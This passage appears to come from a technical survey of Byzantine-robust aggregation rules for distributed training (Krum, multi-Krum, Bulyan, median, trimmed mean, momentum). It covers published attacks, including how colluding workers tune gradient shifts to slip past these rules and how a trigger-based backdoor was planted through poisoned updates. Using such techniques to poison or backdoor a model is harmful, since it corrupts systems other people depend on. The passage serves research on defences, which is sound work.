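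Changing n or f doesn't settle the comparison either, because the two ranges always overlap. Multi-Krum's upper bound is always at least n/(n − 2f), and Krum's lower bound is always below that. Multi-Krum's upper bound is never worse than Krum's, but at f = 30 its lower bound is 3.00 and Krum's is 2.33. At f = 40, the two guarantees are almost identical. Bareilles and colleagues say in their abstract that multi-Krum's bounds are "never worse than Krum's", which is true only of the upper bounds.

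The practical case for multi-Krum is based on experiments. Bareilles and colleagues list several published comparisons in which it beats Krum on both robustness and speed. κ* describes only the worst input, which may be rare in training.

### Three clusters that mislead multi-Krum

Multi-Krum's lower bound comes from an input with three clusters. With n = 100 and f = 10, ten contributions are at −1, eighty at 0 and ten at 0.999. The zeros have the lowest scores because they form the largest cluster. The contributions at 0.999 score slightly lower than those at −1 because they are slightly closer to the zeros. With m = 90, the server therefore keeps the eighty zeros and the ten contributions at 0.999, and outputs their average, about 0.111.

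Suppose the contributions at 0.999 were the hostile ones. The honest mean is then −0.111, so the output is on the opposite side of zero and twice as far from the honest mean as zero is. The squared error is 0.049 and the honest variance is 0.099, a ratio of 0.5. In general, the construction gives κ* ≥ 4f/(n − 2f), four times the minimum for any rule. The construction requires n > 3f so that the middle cluster is larger than either of the others. When n is between 2f and 3f, only the general minimum is known.

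A smaller m would have avoided the error. With m ≤ 80 the server keeps only zeros, and the ratio is 0.125 whichever small cluster is honest. The larger m added ten places to the average, and the attackers took them all. The selection for those places is also unstable, since moving the hostile cluster from 0.999 to 1.001 flips the output to −0.111. This jump is a problem for ACFA, which needs separate machines to reach matching results.

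### One neighbour more or less

The 2026 analysis by Bareilles and colleagues uses a slightly different score from the 2017 rule by Blanchard and colleagues. The 2017 rule adds up the distances to n − f − 2 other contributions. The 2026 version counts n − f points including the contribution itself, so it uses n − f − 1 others. Bareilles and colleagues remark that the two definitions describe the same object, but the extra neighbour can change the result. In the seven-number example with 10s, each contribution has four neighbours instead of three. The contribution 0.95 then scores 0.17 and 1.0 scores 0.1425, so Krum outputs 1.0 instead of 0.95. Multi-Krum with m = 3 still keeps the same three numbers.

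Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, made this change deliberately to tolerate any minority of attackers, and called the new versions Krum* and Multi-Krum*. Suppose three of seven contributors are hostile and all send 10. With f = 3, the 2017 rule scores each contribution by its distances to its two nearest neighbours. Each 10 has two identical copies, so it scores zero and wins. With three neighbours, the score for each 10 must also include its distance to an honest contributor's number. The extra neighbour therefore allows the 2026 analysis to require only n > 2f, while the 2017 theorem needs n ≥ 2f + 3.

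The numerical bounds apply to the newer version, but they change little for the original when f is well below half of n. The two-lemma argument still works, but the guaranteed overlap shrinks by one contribution to n − 2f − 1. For n = 100 and f = 10, this raises the upper bound for Krum from 6.56 to 6.64.

### Earlier proofs of resilience

Bareilles and colleagues describe their result, which is on the ICLR 2026 programme, as "the first proof that MultiKrum is a robust aggregation rule". Two earlier papers contradict this. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) describes a training system built around multi-Krum and includes a resilience proof in its supplement, *Supplementary proofs*. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019), presented at a conference in 2020, gives essentially the same proof. El-Mhamdi also co-wrote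 the 2026 analysis, which cites both papers but does not discuss their proofs.

Their theorem shows that multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, as the original paper proved for Krum, for every m up to n − f − 2 when n ≥ 2f + 3. The proof shows that even the worst-scoring selected vector has an expected value within a certain distance of the true gradient. The average of points inside a ball is also inside the ball, so the averaged output has the same guarantee.

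This theorem needs the same assumptions about the honest gradients as Krum's. With m = n − f − 2, the derivation gives the same noise factor η as for Krum, although the lemma as printed gives a smaller one. The theorem therefore supports a gain in speed but not in robustness.

One step of the proof also needs correcting, because it assumes that a selected Byzantine vector scores no higher than any honest vector. This is true of Krum's single winner, but a vector in mth place can score higher than honest vectors ranked above it. The server always leaves out some honest vectors, and the selected Byzantine vector scores no higher than those. The proof can use them for the comparison instead, but this requires a larger η.

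The 2022 paper is a more serious challenge to the claim. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a worst-case bound on Multi-Krum*, the version with the extra neighbour, without any assumption about where the honest vectors come from. For f < n/2 and m ≤ n − f, the output lies within λ·D of the honest average, where D is the greatest distance between two honest vectors and

λ = ( 1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) ) · min{ 1, (n − m)/(n − f) }

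Like the 2026 bound, this one improves as m grows. It also implies that κ* is finite, because D² is at most 2(n − f) times the honest variance, which gives κ* ≤ 2(n − f)·λ². For n = 100, f = 10 and m = 90, λ is 0.229 and the bound on κ* is about 9.4.

Multi-Krum was already provably robust, in the sense Bareilles and colleagues use, four years before their paper. Their bound is better, at 2.62 instead of 9.4, and it doesn't get worse as the system grows. With 1,000 contributors and 100 attackers, the 2022 bound is about 94, while the 2026 bound is still 2.62. They also gave the first lower bounds specific to the two rules.

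Farhadkhani and colleagues sought robustness from the honest contributions as well as from the aggregation rule. Each honest worker sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, which brings the honest vectors closer together and leaves attackers less room to distort the result. They tested Multi-Krum* with m = n − f on handwritten digits, with seven hostile workers among 15, the largest minority possible. A very long running average, in which each new gradient had a weight of only 0.001, improved accuracy for Multi-Krum* and the five other rules with a finite λ, but required more training steps.

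### The cost when nobody attacks

Damaskinos and colleagues built their system, AggregaThor, on TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework. A robust rule was not enough to secure it, because TensorFlow let any machine in a cluster run operations on any other, so a hostile worker could overwrite the shared parameters without submitting a gradient. The researchers patched TensorFlow to stop this and made their rules accept vectors with infinite or undefined entries, which a malicious worker might well send.

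The AggregaThor paper measured the overhead with 19 workers, one parameter server and no attackers. The workers trained a convolutional network of 1.75 million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with f set to 4. Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan, the subject of the next section, 43% longer. Part of this overhead comes from the AggregaThor framework, which was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging.

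Damaskinos and colleagues attribute the overhead to computation at the server, not to the discarded gradients. With mini-batches of 250 examples, even a median-based rule, which keeps the equivalent of one gradient, needed no more updates than averaging. Aggregation took 27% of the running time with multi-Krum and 52% with Bulyan. These shares fall for models whose gradients take longer to compute, so the 19% overhead, measured on one setup, could be quite different elsewhere. With mini-batches of 20, multi-Krum still reached the accuracy of averaging, but the median-based rule did not.

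The tests of AggregaThor with faulty workers were mild, and neither involved attackers who tried to look honest. In one, a worker sent corrupted data, and ordinary TensorFlow diverged while AggregaThor trained almost normally. In the other, eight of the 19 workers sent gradients over a fast protocol that does not resend lost data, and the researchers treated the damaged gradients as Byzantine. On a network that dropped 10% of packets, AggregaThor reached 30% accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow with a reliable protocol.

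In theory, the slowdown without attackers depends on how many gradients the server averages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues put multi-Krum's speed at m/n times that of averaging, with m = n − f − 2. For 100 workers and f = 10, this is 88%, whereas Krum may fall to 1%. The AggregaThor paper gives √(m/n) instead, or 94%. The square root applies when comparing the errors left after the same number of noisy steps, and m/n applies when comparing how many steps are needed to reach the same error.

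The later paper's main proposal is multi-Bulyan, which runs multi-Krum repeatedly and then trims the results coordinate by coordinate. Without attackers, its speed is (n − 2f − 2)/n times that of averaging, or 78% in the same example. El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 11 workers, f = 2 and no attack. Multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan did almost as well as averaging, and the median did noticeably worse.

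As with Krum, the computation for multi-Krum and multi-Bulyan grows with the square of the number of workers. In tests on one graphics card with ten million parameters, multi-Krum was faster than the standard software's median for up to 17 workers, and multi-Bulyan was faster for up to 15. Multi-Bulyan also needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so 100 workers can include at most 24 attackers, half the number that multi-Krum's 2019 theorem allows.

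## Bulyan (2018): attacks concentrated on one coordinate

Krum compares two vectors by a single distance that adds up their differences in all coordinates. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed how attackers can exploit this sum. When a model has many parameters, honest vectors differ slightly in every coordinate, and these differences add up to a large distance. An attacker can match the honest average almost everywhere, put a huge error into one coordinate, and still look close. Their defence, Bulyan, runs Krum several times and then discards extreme values in each coordinate separately.

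### Close in total, far off in one coordinate

Suppose seven contributors, one of them hostile, train a model with 100 parameters. Each contributor submits an estimate of the gradient, and we write each estimate as its error from the true gradient. The six honest vectors have an error of +1 or −1 in every coordinate, and any two of them disagree in exactly 50 coordinates. Each disagreement is a difference of 2, which adds 4 to the squared distance between the two vectors, so that squared distance is 50 × 4 = 200.

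The hostile vector has 0 in the first 99 coordinates and 9 in the last. In the last coordinate, three honest vectors have +1 and three have −1. The squared distance from the hostile vector is 99 + 8² = 163 to the first three and 99 + 10² = 199 to the other three. The hostile vector is therefore closer to every honest vector than any two honest vectors are to each other.

With n = 7 and f = 1, Krum scores each vector on its four nearest neighbours. The hostile vector scores 3 × 163 + 199 = 688, and the best honest score is 163 + 3 × 200 = 763, so Krum outputs the hostile vector. That vector is off by 9 in a coordinate where no honest vector is off by more than 1. Krum therefore does worse here than the plain average, which would be off by only 9/7, or about 1.29.

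An attacker can hide a larger error in one coordinate when the model has more parameters. If honest noise has a standard deviation of σ in each of d coordinates, the squared distance between two honest vectors is about 2dσ². A vector that equals the true gradient except for an error of γ in one coordinate is at a squared distance of about dσ² + γ² from an honest vector. It is therefore closer to an honest vector than two honest vectors are to each other, as long as γ is below √d·σ. In a model with a million parameters, the attacker can shift one coordinate by almost 1,000σ.

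Attackers can use a larger γ if they all submit the same vector, because the copies are at distance zero from one another. With n = 57 and f = 27, Krum scores each vector on its 28 nearest neighbours. For a hostile vector, these are 26 copies and two honest vectors, so it scores about 2(dσ² + γ²). An honest vector scores about 56dσ². Krum picks the lowest score, so it selects a hostile vector until γ reaches about 5.2√d·σ.

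This is consistent with Krum's theorem, which limits the expected output's total distance from the true gradient but not how much of that distance falls on one coordinate. The theorem also does not guarantee that the nearly flat region where training ends corresponds to a good model. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault argue that convergence is not enough because a steady push on one parameter can lead training to a poor model.

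### The median and the trimmed mean

The natural response is to examine each coordinate on its own. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* analyses two rules that do this. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values in each coordinate. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. The table shows what each rule outputs in the attacked coordinate of the example, where the honest mean is 0.

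| Rule | Output in the attacked coordinate |
|---|---|
| Krum | 9 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 6 | 1.67 |
| Plain average | 1.29 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.2 |

The server can compute the median without knowing f, as long as honest workers are in the majority by some margin. To use the trimmed mean, it must choose how many values to drop at each end, which must be at least the number of attackers. Setting this number too high is safe but discards more honest values than necessary.

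The rules also differ in what they require of honest gradients. The guarantee for the median needs only a limit on how lopsided their distribution is, while the guarantee for the trimmed mean needs extreme values to be very rare. In return, the trimmed mean has a smaller error. If each of n workers holds N data points and f of the workers are hostile, the error is of order

(f/n)/√N + 1/√(nN)

The first term is the bias attackers can cause, and the second is the error that limited data would cause even if every worker were honest. No rule can improve on this dependence on f, n and N. The median adds a term of order 1/N because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. This extra term matters mainly when each worker holds fewer data points than there are workers.

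These results guarantee little for large neural networks. The median theorem requires several times more workers than parameters. The trimmed-mean bound has no such requirement, but it grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The experiments went well beyond these limits. In one, 40 machines trained a simple linear classifier on handwritten digits, and two of them used labels in which every digit y was replaced by 9 − y. The plain average reached 88.0% accuracy without the bad machines. With them, it reached 76.8%, while the median reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%. The bad machines computed their gradients correctly from false labels, so their vectors were moderate in size.

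In a different test, the coordinate-wise median converged to a bad solution. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) trained a network on handwritten digits with 20 workers and replaced six of the gradients with the negative of the sum of the honest ones, multiplied by 10²⁰. Training with Krum was slow but reached normal accuracy, and multi-Krum did better.

The likely reason is that the hostile values shift the median. In each coordinate, all six lie at the end opposite to the gradient, so the median of the 20 values falls between the fourth and fifth of the 14 honest ones, counting from that end. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the median is just over half a standard deviation from their mean, in the wrong direction. Where the true gradient is smaller than this shift, the median has the wrong sign, which can happen in every coordinate at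 once.

### Corruption spread across different workers

So far, the bad values have all come from a fixed group of workers. Xie and colleagues also considered a broader model of corruption, in which up to f of the n values in each coordinate may be wrong, and the affected workers may differ from one coordinate to the next. Every worker's vector may then be partly corrupt. This can happen when faults in memory or on the network change individual numbers, or when several servers each store part of the model and an attacker controls the traffic to one of them.

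Xie and colleagues prove that no rule that outputs one of the submitted vectors can withstand an attack that corrupts just one value per coordinate. The attacker corrupts the first coordinate of the first worker's vector, the second coordinate of the second worker's, and so on through all n workers. Every vector then contains one arbitrarily large error, so the output does too, whichever vector the rule picks. Krum therefore fails, and so does multi-Krum, because averaging m corrupted vectors only divides each error by m.

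The median handles this case easily, since each coordinate has n − 1 good values. Xie and colleagues confirmed the difference by flipping four bits in one of the 20 values in each of the first 1,000 coordinates. Training with Krum or multi-Krum got stuck at bad solutions whatever the value of f, but it succeeded with the median and with "mean around median", which averages the n − f values nearest to the median in each coordinate.

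### Bulyan's two stages

Bulyan examines both whole vectors and single coordinates. In each round, the server carries out these steps:

1. It runs Krum on all the vectors it has received.
2. It moves the winner to a selection set and runs Krum again on the vectors that remain, until the set contains n − 2f vectors.
3. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the selected values.
4. It averages the n − 4f selected values closest to that median, and the result is the output in that coordinate.

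In the seven-vector example, the server selects five vectors and averages three values per coordinate. The first Krum run picks the hostile vector. The six honest vectors are all equally far apart, so they tie, and the server uses the workers' identifiers to choose the other four. If two of the four have +1 in the attacked coordinate and two have −1, the selected values are −1, −1, 1, 1 and 9. The median is 1, the three values closest to it are 1, 1 and −1, and the output is their average, 0.33. Any other choice of four gives 1 or −1, so the average never includes the 9.

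At most f of the n − 2f selected vectors are hostile, so honest values form a majority in every coordinate and the median lies within their range. A hostile value can still be among the n − 4f that the server averages, but only if the server leaves out at least f + 1 honest values that are at least as far from the median. An attacker can therefore influence a coordinate only with values that are no farther from the median than some honest values.

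El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault put the error an attacker can still cause in each coordinate at order σ/√d. If σ is the noise in the whole vector, this is the noise in a single coordinate when it is spread evenly. The error an attacker can cause in any one coordinate no longer grows with the size of the model, although small errors in many coordinates can still add up. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that uses such errors to get past Bulyan.

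The second stage also protects against the scattered corruption described above, although Xie and colleagues did not test Bulyan. Whichever vectors the Krum runs select, at most f of their values in each coordinate are bad, which is still a minority.

It is less clear how much the Krum stage contributes. It removes the enormous vectors that defeated the plain median, but the mean around median also withstood them, and the theorem for that rule covers any minority of attackers. According to Guerraoui and colleagues, Bulyan satisfies the same noise condition as Krum, with the same factor η. For 23 workers and f = 5, this factor is 11.3, whereas the theorem by Xie and colleagues gives the coordinate-wise median a factor of 4.2. The median's guarantee therefore holds under more noise, but this doesn't show which rule performs better in practice.

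### Why Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 vectors to tolerate up to f hostile ones. The second stage needs at least 2f + 1 selected vectors, so that honest values outnumber hostile ones. Each Krum run needs at least 2f + 3 vectors to choose from. Before the last of the 2f + 1 selections, the server has already set aside 2f vectors and must have 2f + 3 left, so it must start with 4f + 3.

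This argument doesn't quite hold for the original algorithm, which selects n − 2f vectors and so leaves only 2f + 1 for the last run. That run compares each vector with its f − 1 nearest neighbours. If f hostile vectors are identical, those neighbours are all at distance zero, and one of the hostile vectors can be selected however far they are from the honest ones. This does little harm, because the second stage tolerates f hostile vectors in the selection. Guerraoui and colleagues describe a version that avoids the problem by selecting n − 2f − 2 vectors and averaging n − 4f − 2 values per coordinate.

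Bulyan's requirement roughly halves the number of attackers that the server can allow for.

| n | Largest f for Krum | Largest f for Bulyan |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 (36%) | 2 (18%) |
| 23 | 10 (43%) | 5 (22%) |
| 51 | 24 (47%) | 12 (24%) |

Bulyan also discards more information. In all three rows, when f is at Bulyan's limit, the server averages only n − 4f = 3 values per coordinate, so with 51 workers the output is much noisier than a plain average.

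### The original experiments

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault tested the attack on two image tasks. They trained a fully connected network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST's handwritten digits and a convolutional network on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The attackers, who knew the honest gradients, averaged them, added a large number to one coordinate and submitted the result.

The targets were Krum and a rule based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the vectors. The MNIST experiments used 30 honest workers and 27 attackers, and the CIFAR-10 experiments used 21 honest workers and 18 attackers. In both cases, this is the most attackers that Krum's theorem allows for the total number of workers (57 and 39). The attack badly damaged training under both rules, and the researchers rated its effectiveness from "strong to utmost".

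The 2018 paper tested Bulyan with 30 honest workers and nine attackers, the most attackers that Bulyan's condition allows among 39 workers. With large enough mini-batches, the model learned as though the server had used only honest gradients.

Attackers therefore made up 23% of the workers in Bulyan's test, compared with 47% in Krum's test on MNIST. This difference exaggerates the contrast between the two defences, but Krum would probably have failed against the smaller group too. With n = 39 and f = 9, a hostile vector has 28 neighbours, of which only eight can be copies of itself. By the same calculation as before, Krum selects it if its error is below about 1.3√d·σ. This limit is a quarter of the error attackers could achieve on MNIST, but for a network with 80,000 parameters it is still nearly 400 times the normal noise in one coordinate.

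### A replication in 2026

Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, repeated the one-coordinate attack while testing the coordinator-free ACFA system. Three of the 16 contributors were hostile, and they colluded in one run but not in the other. Multi-Krum selected all three hostile vectors both times. Its error in the attacked coordinate was 2.29 with collusion and 2.35 without it, while Bulyan's error was 0.00 in both runs.

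Multi-Krum averaged n − f − 2 = 11 vectors in this test. If the honest vectors contributed little to the error, a bias of 2.29 means each hostile vector was off by about 8.4, and averaging reduced this by a factor of nearly four. Bulyan's 0.00 suggests that honest values varied very little in the attacked coordinate, because trimming noisy values normally leaves some error. The two runs confirm how the attack works but don't show how much it would harm a trained model.

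Gillespie offers Bulyan as an option in ACFA but uses multi-Krum by default. The main prototype has ten nodes, three of them hostile. With f = 3, multi-Krum needs nine contributions, while Bulyan needs 15. With ten nodes, Bulyan can tolerate only one attacker.

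## A Little Is Enough (2019): attacks hidden inside honest variation

Bulyan stops attackers who put a huge error into one coordinate, but it does much less against those who put a small error into every coordinate, where no single value looks out of place. Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg describe such an attack in *A Little Is Enough*. The hostile workers estimate how much honest contributions vary, then all submit the same vector, which differs from the honest average by about as much as an honest vector might. The difference has the same sign in every round, so errors that would be harmless once add up over training.

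### Choosing the size of the shift

In each coordinate j, the attackers estimate the mean μⱼ and the standard deviation σⱼ of the honest values. Every hostile worker then submits

μⱼ + z·σⱼ

The attackers do not need to see the honest vectors if all workers draw their data from the same source. They can compute honest gradients from their own data and use the mean and standard deviation of those. However, a conference reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* pointed out that the paper did not specify whether the attackers in its experiments were limited to their own data.

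The attackers choose z so that their shared value is likely to be the median in its coordinate. They supply f of the n values themselves, and to complete a majority they need s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f honest values that lie even farther out than theirs. They therefore take the largest z for which

Φ(z) ≤ (n − f − s)/(n − f)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. For n = 51 and f = 12, s is 14, so 14 of the 39 honest values must lie beyond the hostile one. The right-hand side is 25/39, or 0.641, and z is about 0.36.

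This formula is a reviewer's restatement. The preprint has (n − s)/n on the right-hand side, which gives z = 0.60 for the same numbers. That is too large, because only about 11 of 39 honest values would lie beyond 0.60σ.

The experiments used larger shifts than either formula allows: 1.5σ on handwritten digits and 1σ on colour photographs. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg based the 1.5 on an example with 24 hostile workers among 50, but at most 12 of the 51 workers in their main tests were hostile. Twelve hostile workers cannot move the median of 51 values by much more than 0.36σ, however extreme their values are. Krum is more vulnerable than the median because it accepts or rejects whole vectors.

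### Why Krum selects the hostile vector

Suppose the two attackers among the seven contributors both send 0.85, about one standard deviation below the honest mean of 1.03. The three nearest neighbours of each 0.85 are the other 0.85, 0.8 and 0.95, so its score is 0 + 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125. The lowest score among the honest values is 0.0225, for 0.95, so Krum outputs 0.85.

| Rule | Output | Distance from the honest mean |
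|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 3 | 0.883 | 0.147 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping two values at each end | 0.933 | 0.097 |
| Median | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Plain average | 0.979 | 0.051 |

Every robust rule in the table does worse than the plain average. Identical hostile vectors have an advantage under Krum because they are each other's nearest neighbours. If the second attacker had sent a distant value instead, 0.85 would have scored 0.035, the same as 0.95 and 1.0.

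In a model with many parameters, the attackers hardly need this help. As in the attack on one coordinate, the hostile vector has no random noise of its own, so with d parameters its squared distance from an honest vector is only about (1 + z²)dσ², compared with 2dσ² between two honest vectors. For z below 1, it is closer to the honest vectors than they are to one another. At z = 1 the distances are equal, and a single copy is enough to give it a better score. With 12 attackers among 51 contributors, each hostile vector has 11 copies among its 37 neighbours, and by this calculation it scores better than the honest vectors until z reaches about 1.36. Krum also selected hostile vectors in the test at 1.5σ, so the calculation, which assumes even and independent noise, somewhat understates the danger.

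### Accuracy under attack

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg used the same datasets and network designs as the Bulyan paper. To see how large a shift would do damage, they first applied it to every worker and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% with a shift of 0.5σ and to 20.9% with 1σ. Accuracy on MNIST fell less, from 96.1% to 82.4% with 1σ and to 77.8% with 1.5σ.

In the main CIFAR-10 test, a fifth of the workers were hostile and shifted their values by 1σ. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 66% for Krum, 52% for Bulyan, 45% for the trimmed mean and 28% for plain averaging. These must be proportions of the original accuracy, which was only 59.6% and could not fall by 66 points. The table converts them to remaining accuracy. It also shows the success of a second attack, described below, in which 12 of the 51 workers planted a backdoor.

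| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy under the shift attack | Backdoor success, MNIST | Backdoor success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | about 43% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | about 33% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | about 29% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | about 20% | 100% | 95.1% |

Krum's 20% accuracy is almost the same as when every worker applied the shift, which suggests that Krum selected a hostile vector in nearly every round. Even when only 5% of the workers were hostile, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

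The "trimmed mean" in these tests averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median, as Bulyan does in its second stage. Bulyan did worse because its first stage can raise the proportion of hostile vectors. In the MNIST test, the vectors from all 12 hostile workers could be among the 27 that Bulyan selects. The median in each coordinate would then be either the hostile value or the second most extreme honest one.

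A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger appears in the input. In this MNIST experiment, the trigger was a bright square in the corner of an image, and the chosen answer was always class 0. The attackers trained a copy of the model to respond to the trigger, then moved every parameter to within 0.2σ of the honest mean before submitting it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point, so monitoring accuracy alone would have been unlikely to reveal the attack.

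Plain averaging did best in both tests because it diluted the hostile values with many honest ones. But a single attacker could control the average by sending a huge vector. With a larger shift and more weight on the trigger, the backdoor also worked on every MNIST test image, even against averaging.

### What the attack shows about the variance condition

For n = 51 and f = 12, the factor η in Krum's theorem is about 23.5, so the theorem requires honest noise to be below 4.3% of the gradient's length. If the noise in the MNIST test had been that low, a shift of 1.5σ in every coordinate would have been at most 6.4% of the gradient's length, and the step would still have gone almost straight downhill. Since the attack did serious damage, the noise must have been well above the limit for much of the training. This assumes that each submission comes from one gradient step.

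According to the published abstract of *A Little Is Enough*, the attack depends on high enough variance between the workers' gradients. One reviewer was surprised that the main text did not examine this further, and asked whether it was a tautology that defences fail outside their own assumptions. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but the experiments are still informative because they show that the assumption fails on two standard tasks with an ordinary mini-batch of 83 examples.

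Guerraoui and colleagues found that larger mini-batches helped against the same attack on Fashion-MNIST, even in differentially private training.

### A small step uphill

A Little Is Enough shifts every parameter in the same direction, regardless of the gradient's direction. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) instead aim directly against the gradient. Every attacker submits −ε·v̄, where v̄ is the average of the honest gradients and ε is a small positive number. If the server adopts this vector, its step raises the loss. The 2017 tests of Krum also used reversed gradients, but scaled them up so much that Krum could easily reject them.

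The theorem on Krum has four conditions:

- n = 2f + 3, so there are as many attackers as Krum's own theorem allows.
- The honest gradients have the same expected value g, and none is farther from v̄ than the length of v̄.
- Any two honest gradients are at least ε·‖v̄‖ apart.
- n − f > 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2.

Krum then selects −ε·v̄, and the inner product of its expected output with g is negative.

The proof again relies on the advantage of identical vectors. All but two of a hostile vector's neighbours are copies of it, so its score is the sum of two squared distances, each at most (2 + ε)²·‖v̄‖². An honest vector has no copies, and each of its n − f − 2 neighbours is at least ε·‖v̄‖ away, so its score grows with the number of workers while the hostile score does not. The theorem guarantees that the attack works with more than 20 honest workers when ε = 1, and with more than 884 when ε = 0.1.

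Xie and colleagues conclude that limiting the distance between a rule's output and the true gradient is not enough. They propose a definition of robustness that requires the inner product of the two to be non-negative. But Krum's original guarantee already requires a positive inner product, so Krum's noise condition must have failed wherever their theorem guarantees that the attack succeeds. They note that this condition is less likely to hold as training converges.

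In a small example from the paper, six honest workers submit 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers each submit −0.1. Krum outputs −0.1, although the honest mean is 0.217. The attack relies on noise in the honest values, so it fails against the five honest numbers used earlier, whose mean is about six times their standard deviation. Two attackers sending −0.1 would score 1.91 there, compared with 0.0475 for the best honest number.

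The experiments trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, 11 of them hostile, and started the attack after training had made some progress. Krum failed at small ε and at ε = 1, but withstood ε = 10. With only 14 honest workers, none of the successful attacks met the theorem's last condition, so Krum is more vulnerable in practice than the theorem implies. A plain average would have kept the right direction at ε = 0.1, with a step about half the normal length. The coordinate-wise median is vulnerable to large reversed vectors rather than small ones.

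### Searching for the strongest attack

Attackers can also adjust the shift to the aggregation rule they face. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) describes an attacker that averages the honest updates it knows about and picks a harmful direction, such as the reverse of that average. It then looks for the greatest distance it can move from the average in that direction without the rule rejecting the result. An attacker who does not know the rule keeps its update close to the honest ones, assuming that any robust rule will reject distant vectors.

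In one CIFAR-10 test, the attackers could not see the honest workers' updates and had to estimate them from their own data. The search reduced accuracy by 45.6% when they knew the aggregation rule and by 44.5% when they did not, so keeping the rule secret offered almost no protection. A Little Is Enough reduced accuracy by 30.0% in the same test. Against Krum on the Purchase dataset, the new attacks did 15 to 60 times as much damage as earlier ones.

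Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also propose a defence called divide-and-conquer. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards a fixed share of those farthest along it. This reduced the largest loss of accuracy on the CIFAR-10 task from 36.8% with existing rules to 6.1%, even though the attacks included one designed for the new defence. The defence's guarantee holds only if honest updates are independent draws from one distribution.

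### Why a rule without memory cannot correct a small bias

Krum, multi-Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean treat each round separately. The server applies the rule to a set of vectors and keeps no record of who sent each one.

Suppose 100 workers each submit one number per round, and up to ten of them may be hostile. In the first case, everyone is honest and each worker's noisy gradient is 10 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 0.5. In the second case, the true gradient is 0 and the 90 honest workers always send 0, while the ten hostile workers together send about five 10s each round. The server receives much the same numbers in both cases, so its estimate must be wrong in at least one of them. Further rounds do not help unless the server records which worker sent each number, in which case the records would soon show that all the 10s in the second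 case came from the same ten workers.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proves a general limit on methods that ignore which worker sent which gradient. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the expected loss after any number of rounds t stays above its minimum by at least a constant times δσ²/μ. Here δ is the share of hostile workers, σ² is the variance of an honest gradient, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) hostile workers, which is about 32 for 1,000 rounds.

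The paper's introduction says that attackers can eventually make any such method diverge. The theorem proves the weaker result that training cannot reduce the error below a certain minimum, though this minimum can be very large when μ is small. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) also cautions that such lower bounds do not mean that every method without memory fails on every problem.

Memory helps only if the attackers keep the same identities. If different workers could turn hostile in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Xie and colleagues tested this setting by replacing a new random subset of the gradients each round. Karimireddy and colleagues assume a fixed set of attackers and suggest registering participants in advance, which also makes it harder for one attacker to pose as many.

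### How momentum shrinks honest noise

Karimireddy and colleagues give the memory to the workers. Each honest worker i sends its momentum mᵢ instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, and updates it in every round:

mᵢ ← (1 − β)·gᵢ + β·mᵢ

The number β lies between 0 and 1, and the result averages roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. If the noise is independent between rounds, β = 0.9 eventually makes it about 4.4 times smaller, and β = 0.99 about 14 times smaller. Averaging does not remove a bias that attackers repeat in every round.

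Suppose the differences between the five honest numbers in the earlier example were pure noise. With momentum at β = 0.9, the honest contributions would settle to within about 0.04 of the true gradient, and a pair of attackers at 0.85 would stand out clearly. To stay hidden, the attackers would have to move closer, so momentum would reduce the bias they could cause by a factor of about 4.4 even if the defence never identified them.

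Worker momentum also makes Krum's noise condition easier to meet. With 12 attackers among 51 workers and β = 0.99, the noise in a single gradient could be up to 60% of the true gradient's length, compared with 4.3% without momentum. This calculation assumes that the true gradient hardly changes over the steps being averaged. The older gradients come from earlier parameter values, so stronger momentum requires smaller steps.

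With a suitable aggregation rule, Karimireddy and colleagues show that the average squared length of the gradient falls towards zero over T rounds, approximately as

√( (σ²/T)·(1/n + δ) )

The minimum error that limits methods without memory no longer applies, but attackers still slow training. If ten of 100 workers are hostile, this formula implies that training takes about 11 times as many rounds as it would without attackers, ignoring constants.

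### Centred clipping

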